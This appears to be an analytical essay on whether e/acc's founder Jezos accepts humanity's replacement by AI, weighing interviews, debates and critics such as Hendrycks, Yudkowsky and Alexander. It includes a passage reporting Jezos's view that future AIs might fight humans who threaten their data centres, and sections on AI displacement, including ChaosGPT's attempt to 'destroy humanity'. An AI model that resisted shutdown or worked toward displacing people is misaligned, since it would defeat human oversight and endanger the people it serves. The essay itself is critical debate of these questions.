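Later accounts differ and rest on personal impressions. In the LessWrong discussion *What is up with e/acc*, one participant thought that many in e/acc were focused on AI as humanity's successor, then added that Jezos, at least, seemed to be. Another disagreed and called the successionists "a relatively small, fairly wacky group". A third liked to believe that few in e/acc think humans deserve to be replaced, and counted Jezos instead among people who exaggerate for effect.

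### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks likens advanced AIs to living things and expects the fittest to be those that use more free energy or spread their information through more of space and time. The founders of e/acc describe nearly the same process and want to speed it up. Hendrycks, however, compares dangerous AIs to an invasive species and wants social and technical measures to prevent humans from becoming "a second-class species".

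His argument is awkward for e/acc because it starts from much of the movement's own evolutionary story. If competition favours whatever captures the most energy, and machines will be better at that than we are, then more competition brings our displacement closer, which is a reason to slow down. Only someone who doesn't mind being displaced, or who thinks the machines will look after the people they displace, can accept that story and still call for speed.

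Hendrycks and two co-authors also treated accelerationism as a possible motive for deliberately releasing dangerous AIs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes ChaosGPT, an autonomous agent that someone built from OpenAI's GPT-4 a month after the model's release and instructed to "destroy humanity". It got as far as compiling research on nuclear weapons and sending tweets. The paper then defines accelerationism as the wish to develop AI as rapidly as possible without restrictions. That definition doesn't mention replacing humans. To show that some people welcome displacement, the paper cites Page, Sutton and the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, none of whom founded e/acc. Schmidhuber said that humans "will not remain the crown of creation" in the long run.

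Some critics read too much into such remarks. In a comment on *AI #40*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, a reader complained that Critch had treated another of Schmidhuber's remarks as praise for extinction when it "literally says nothing about human extinction being good". *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) applies the label "AI collaborationists" both to people who say we shouldn't fear succession and to specialists who get rich by automating other people's jobs. Someone who automates jobs may do real harm without expressing any opinion on whether humanity should continue.

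### What the critics want to keep

Yudkowsky's objection to replacing humanity with machines concerns what the machines would value. He argued in his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile" that human values have many parts, and that a future shaped by a mind lacking even one of them could be almost worthless. A mind that shared all our values except boredom, for instance, might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. His argument doesn't require the inhabitants of a good future to have human bodies, but they do have to inherit much of what humans care about, and he doesn't expect that to happen by accident.

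In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander wrote that he could accept a galaxy of robots and cyborgs with politics, monuments and an art we couldn't follow, even if the humans back on Earth eventually died out. He objected to a future in which a paperclip-maker that felt nothing killed everyone. He hoped that any successors would be conscious, distinct individuals who cared about art, science and philosophy.

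Even a successor that met those conditions would not be entitled to kill us. Alexander imagines a fleet of aliens, more advanced than humans and just as conscious, coming to wipe us out and take the Earth's resources. If a clever trick could defeat them, he thinks even Page would want to use it. The reason is that people keep their right to life, liberty and property even when something more intelligent arrives. Alexander would be most willing to be replaced by AI if it "didn't want to replace us by force".

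He also doubts that people could avoid the problem by merging with machines, which matters for the hope that existing minds might be "transduced". For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, grandmasters working with chess programs could beat the programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects that by the time anyone can merge a brain with an AI, the combination will already be worse than the AI alone.

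E/acc's founders say there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, meaning clever systems with no inner experience, because conscious ones will outcompete them. One reader of Mowshowitz's article therefore called it "literally entirely false" that Jezos doesn't care about consciousness, and on the evidence of the "Notes" that reader was right. Others pointed out that the argument depends heavily on this prediction. One wrote that if the first AGI is likely to be unconscious, anyone who wants to preserve consciousness has a reason not to hurry. Another thought that consciousness probably does give a mind an advantage but doubted that fun or happiness does, so competition might leave a universe of conscious but joyless minds.

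Critics on the safety side have a related problem. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible should, on the face of it, prefer atoms arranged for maximum happiness to atoms arranged as people. *Being nicer than Clippy* makes this point, noting that utilitarians "have paperclipper problems, too". Torres, who is hostile to both camps, argued in Truthdig that their visions of the future are "more or less identical". That fairly describes the spaceships and the digital minds, but it leaves out whether the people now alive get a say in the change and survive it, which is most of what Yudkowsky and Alexander are worried about.

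Yudkowsky's later statements fit this reading. On 9 January 2026 he debated three veterans of transhumanism, Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer sides with the transhumanists, he argued that today's language models are "black boxes" and that a superintelligence built by such methods would lead to human extinction. More asked whether the danger was specific to current technology. Yudkowsky said that any black-box method would cause very similar problems, and that developers would need "extremely different technology" before he saw a chance of it working out well. He objected to building minds that nobody understands. More replied that everyone alive is already dying of old age and that AGI might help, which counts against Yudkowsky's position.

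### Whether anyone asked Jezos

Several readers complained at the time that the critics were describing Jezos's opinions for him. One said Mowshowitz's article showed "a great deal of incuriosity" about what Jezos thought and contained too much about "what Yudkowsky thinks Beff thinks". This reader recommended the "Notes" instead and quoted the passages on biology and consciousness.

The complaint is only partly fair. People may judge a public figure by his published words without interviewing him first, and Jezos had turned down invitations to explain himself. He debated Leahy only after Mowshowitz had published his verdict. Jezos's style also left the same passage open to several readings, and another reader blamed his "layers of irony and nonsense technobabble".

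But the complaint does hold against Yudkowsky's version of the charge, because the "Notes" don't contain the evidence that version needs. The founders wrote about substrates, forks and the stars, but not about whether they expected the people now alive to survive, or what they would do if they became convinced that the answer was no. One reader suggested that a debate would be worth having even if it only established that the two men agreed about the outcome. Yudkowsky had assumed they agreed when he questioned what they would debate, but only Jezos could confirm it.

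## The denials, and what e/acc's founder says about human survival

Yudkowsky had assumed that Jezos agreed with him about what AI would do to people, but by the end of December 2023 Jezos had publicly contradicted this. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Fridman asked Jezos whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans. Jezos said that in the most likely future, people would augment themselves with AI and coexist with AI "not anchored to anything biological". He allowed that "we may dilute ourselves", since many workers might be AIs, but he expected much more prosperity overall.

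With this answer, Jezos denies the fourth step of the charge, that e/acc's founders expect machines to replace humans. He doesn't say whether he would mind if that happened.

Earlier denials are harder to date. A defender whose remarks appeared under Mowshowitz's December article wrote that Jezos had already said he didn't expect AI to kill everyone, but gave no link or date. The founders had faced the question by then. On 11 March 2023 they discussed AI safety with the podcaster Nathan Labenz, and the outline of Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023) includes a segment on whether we are "in the same position as neanderthals, before humans". Another segment is titled "Equanimity amidst the singularity". The titles don't show how anyone answered.

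### Substrates and "zombies"

The defender called it "horrifically disingenuous" to infer from the lines on substrates that someone is fine with murderous AI. The inference fails, because someone who hoped to live on as an upload could have written the same lines. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a long-standing transhumanist mostly agrees with the passage on substrates but still wants people to expand into the solar system this century.

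Jezos's own reason for expecting people to survive, as the defender reported it, is weaker. He held that a world with less consciousness would be worth less than one with more. That is a reason to hope AI won't leave the world without conscious beings, but it isn't evidence that they will survive. It also doesn't rule out replacing eight billion people with eighty billion conscious machines.

The founders also offer no experiment or calculation to support the claim in the "Notes" that "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. One commenter argued on their behalf that evolution gave us consciousness because it was the shortest route to our abilities. That may be true of animals, but engineers can take routes that were closed to evolution, as they did with aeroplanes, which don't flap their wings. Another commenter thought that neither side had much evidence.

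Jezos later made the claim harder to defend by telling Manifold in 2026 that suffering is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics. If physics has no measure of suffering, it presumably has no measure of consciousness either, and then nobody can calculate the thermodynamic disadvantage of lacking it. Even if the claim is true, it implies that consciousness will survive but not that humans will, since conscious machines that outcompeted every human would confirm it.

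### Markets, wolves and dogs

Jezos expects AI to be safe mainly because of the market. He told Fridman that anyone who deploys an AI should be liable for what it does. Customers would then avoid unreliable products, and developers would compete to make reliable ones. When Fridman raised Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans, Jezos replied that for now people do the selecting. He said companies keep running the AIs that are useful to people, much as our ancestors turned wolves into dogs.

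That was a fair description of the AI products of 2023. But liability deters a company only from harms that a court could make it pay for. A firm worth a billion dollars would lose the same amount whether it caused a billion dollars in damage or a trillion, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue it. The comparison with dogs has a similar limit, since breeders could always get rid of a dog that bit them. Fridman raised the more ordinary problem that buyers lack information and some people act in bad faith. Jezos answered that this was why free speech mattered.

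He also told Fridman that the world would converge on "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth". If so, the market protects people only as long as serving them is the fastest way to grow. Jezos thinks humans and AI are a powerful combination, and doubted that AI alone would displace the pair. Alexander's chess example, in which the human partner now adds nothing, is a reason to be less sure.

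When Fridman asked how likely AI was to kill all or most humans, Jezos declined to give a number. He said that the future is chaotic and that people who offer figures are biased towards frightening outcomes. This is a reasonable argument against precise estimates, but chaos undermines optimistic forecasts just as much, and earlier in the interview he had said that physics makes the future "better and grander statistically". He also ranked the concentration of power as a much greater danger than a scenario like *The Terminator*. So he does seem to think, at least roughly, that extinction by AI is unlikely, which doesn't fit Mowshowitz's claim that Jezos thought his own programme would probably kill everyone.

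### The fear of central control

The founders worried about the concentration of power from the start. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a conversation with Andreessen, bayeslord traced the worry to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how new technology might let a few people destroy civilisation. As bayeslord read it, Bostrom's remedy was a world government with universal surveillance and predictive policing. Bayeslord thought people sympathetic to such ideas were gaining money and political influence. Jezos told Fridman that no amount of control would be enough, because someone who is 99.9999% safe can always ask to be safer.

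This reply most strongly suggests that Jezos cares about people, since people suffer under a tyranny. He told Manifold that he would rather die than let a totalitarian government rule through AI. He wants everybody to own a personal AI that is "an extension of themselves", and he proposed a kind of Second Amendment for computing power.

Jezos's argument for spreading AI widely doesn't answer Hendrycks, who expects competition among many AIs to push people aside. Spreading it would prevent one company from dominating the rest, but it would also add competitors. Jezos could be right about the danger of a single controller and still be wrong that many rival AIs would be safe for humans.

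### A meme with a manifesto

After Forbes revealed Jezos's identity, the technology writer Mike Solana said that e/acc was "not even a movement" but a funny, pro-technology meme. Mowshowitz replied that memes don't write manifestos. Jezos told Fridman that he had set out to "engineer a movement of viral optimism".

e/acc's supporters did make jokes. diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023) opens with bayeslord offering the audience timeshares in the singularity. Jezos told Fridman that the humour was deliberate camouflage, because it is hard to argue with a cartoon frog and keep one's dignity. A founder who hides serious claims among jokes has less reason to complain when critics can't tell them apart.

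Solana's claim is more plausible if he meant that most supporters simply want growth. In the conversation with the founders, Andreessen said he thought society needed more technology and economic growth, and that stagnation had deprived people of gains in welfare. When he asked whether that was e/acc, Jezos said, "Nailed it." Fridman later read out four goals from an e/acc blog post, including two that people who wanted humanity gone would be unlikely to support. One was to increase human flourishing through policies that favour population growth, and the other was to develop transport so that humanity could spread beyond the Earth.

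Jezos calls e/acc a thin framework that anyone may "fork", the way programmers copy a project and develop it in their own direction. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had already made a more cautious version called d/acc. Supporters can therefore reject the founder's posthumanism, and their wish for cheaper energy and fewer rules is not evidence of what he thinks about human survival.

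### The debates

The debates that might have tested Jezos's views mostly fell through. According to Mowshowitz, Jezos responded to Patel's invitation by accusing him of promoting dubious cryptocurrencies, and still refused when Patel offered to stream the debate live without a moderator in case Jezos feared unfair treatment. The earlier debate with Hendrycks had also fallen through, so Jezos heard Hendrycks's argument only through Fridman.

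Jezos did debate Leahy in early 2024, for more than two and a half hours, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. The episode's outline includes war, regulation and whether anyone should publish the designs of an F-16 fighter. A chapter on existential risks comes near the end and lasts about nine minutes.

Mowshowitz concluded that Jezos kept moving between modest and strong claims, introducing something sensible with words like "all we are saying is" and asserting something much bolder a few minutes later. He described a reasonable Jezos, a bolder one, and a caustic one who posts on X and did not appear in the debate. Mowshowitz is an opponent, but he said he could happily work with the reasonable version, and he thought several of Jezos's questions to Leahy had no good answers. He also said Jezos briefly admitted to valuing something besides free energy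 and growth for its own sake. That admission leaves room for human lives to matter in themselves, which the Kardashev scale does not.

Jezos's account of his persona partly supports Mowshowitz. He told Manifold that Beff was an "instrumental character", whom he placed at the opposite extreme from prevailing opinion because social media rewarded extremes. His posts may therefore overstate his views, which is a reason to give more weight to the long interviews. But he may also have chosen his reassurances for their effect.

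### "At peace with all these paths"

Hsu pressed him harder than Fridman had. They recorded the Manifold interview for a documentary in mid-2026 at Manifest, a conference in Berkeley. Hsu described someone who accepts that something better than humans might come along but says, "If humans go away, nothing can compensate me for that."

Jezos said he understood the feeling, because evolution favours creatures that want their genes and ideas to last. But he said people have to step outside the game and see every tribe and culture competing for territory, as if in a Petri dish. He called lifelike matter in general precious and wanted a morality that was neutral about substrate. Then he lost his train of thought and asked Hsu what the question had been. He had explained why people want humanity to survive but had not said whether he wanted it himself.

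He said today's AIs have little interest in their own survival. They start up, work from notes like the amnesiac in the film *Memento*, and shut down. But if later AIs want to survive, he argued, humans who threaten to bomb data centres will give them a reason to fight. He would like to "engineer a symbiotic outcome" in which neither side lives off the other and AI helps people become cleverer and live longer. He also wants human culture to make room for the survival of machines.

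He then set out what might happen to human beings:

- They stay biological and unchanged, become less and less fit, and die out.
- They stay biological but alter their genes quickly, perhaps with guidance from machines.
- They merge with machines, through wearable devices or implants.

Purely synthetic minds, "completely unanchored from humans", would also exist. Jezos expects all of this to happen somewhere, and so said he is "just at peace with all these paths happening". He said nobody has the power to stop it, though people can avoid causing needless suffering along the way.

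In that line, Jezos was describing a future with several kinds of being, some of them descended from us, rather than a world of machines alone, though a critic could easily quote it as welcoming extinction. Still, on the first path everyone who stays as they are disappears in the end, and he was at peace with that path too.

Hsu tried again, saying that the doomers might accept hybrids and AIs but would veto any future in which "the little ape-like thing goes away". Jezos replied that his message had always been "to accelerate or die". He meant that those who hold back will lose out to those who don't, and he did not suggest that anyone should kill them. He added that nobody can preserve humanity exactly as it is, since our genes would keep drifting even if we shut down every machine. But that drift takes many thousands of years, and a parent who fears AI is worried about whether her children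 will be alive in 2050.

Later Hsu suggested that the machines needed to capture a star's energy might have brains very different from ours. Jezos agreed, but added that "it doesn't mean we have to leave our brains behind". He called biology "totally underexplored", noting that a brilliant person's brain runs on 20 watts. He would use AI to redesign human genes for life on Mars, where natural selection would otherwise adapt settlers by killing most of them. He said anyone who believes in the biological substrate should "accelerate it". On this view, people may keep their brains if they can keep up, but those who can't have no protection.

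Jezos answered the risk of doom by appealing to "hyperstition", the idea that a belief can help to make itself true. He tells worried people that AI is less likely to kill everyone if they stop thinking about it. This argument has some merit when research into a danger helps to create it, as when a laboratory leaks a virus it was studying. But in the same interview he imagined a civilisation that slows its technology, persuades itself that asteroids are not a problem, and is wiped out by one, so he evidently agrees that ignoring a danger can be fatal.

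One of the filmmakers, John Greer, asked Jezos whether he would want China to stop if America paused its most advanced AI work. Jezos said that both countries would secretly carry on because the rewards were too great. He has softened a little on government, and now thinks some balance between central and local control is important. But he wants no regulation of AI until people work out how it "truly works", whereas Yudkowsky would want nobody to build it until then.

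These answers rule out hostile successionism. Jezos wants people to live longer and fears for their freedom, and he told Fridman that he felt a responsibility to "the future humans" that a larger civilisation could support. The answers don't rule out the weaker form of approving successionism, in which replacement would be acceptable. In 2026 Jezos said he was trying to make civilisation last as long as possible and to "be impartial" about who or what carries it on. Hsu twice gave him the chance to say that losing humanity would be a loss even if machines flourished, but he didn't say it.

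Whether he is a resigned successionist depends on who counts as human. He expects people who refuse to change to die out, and he opposes the controls that might prevent it, but he also expects altered and augmented people to survive. Neither Fridman nor Hsu asked him Yudkowsky's test question, which is whether he would back off if convinced that AI would kill everyone.

### An accelerationist who says yes

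Some accelerationists do defend replacement openly. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)* (2026), Liron Shapira questioned a writer known as Lumpenspace, who put the chance of a universe with no biological humans at about 30%, probably within two generations. Lumpenspace preferred to say that people would be "superseded" rather than eliminated, and hoped it would happen "not too late". He put the chance of a universe with nothing of value close to zero, explaining that very little of what he values about humanity is what we share with monkeys.

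This is successionism that approves of humanity's replacement, but it isn't Jezos's philosophy. Asked whether he was on "Team Beff Jezos", Lumpenspace said he didn't think so. He said he was on "Team Intelligence" and didn't care much about thermodynamics.

His case rests on rejecting the orthogonality thesis. He thinks that as minds become more intelligent, they increasingly aim to gain more intelligence, and that minds with other goals will lose the competition. He said a superintelligence might make a world that looks horrible to us, but it would not have "boring goals" such as making paperclips. Shapira, who puts the chance of extinction by 2050 at about 50%, was willing to accept digital descendants in principle, but objected that people who accept them tend to end up endorsing whatever conquers everything.

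Lumpenspace answered with the example of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans that would have found a modern city terrifying. He is glad that such creatures never got to align us with their values, and he thinks we should be equally reluctant to impose ours on a superintelligence. But we benefited from that history, so naturally we approve of it. If a machine valued only paperclips, humans' failure to align it would be just as good by the machine's values.
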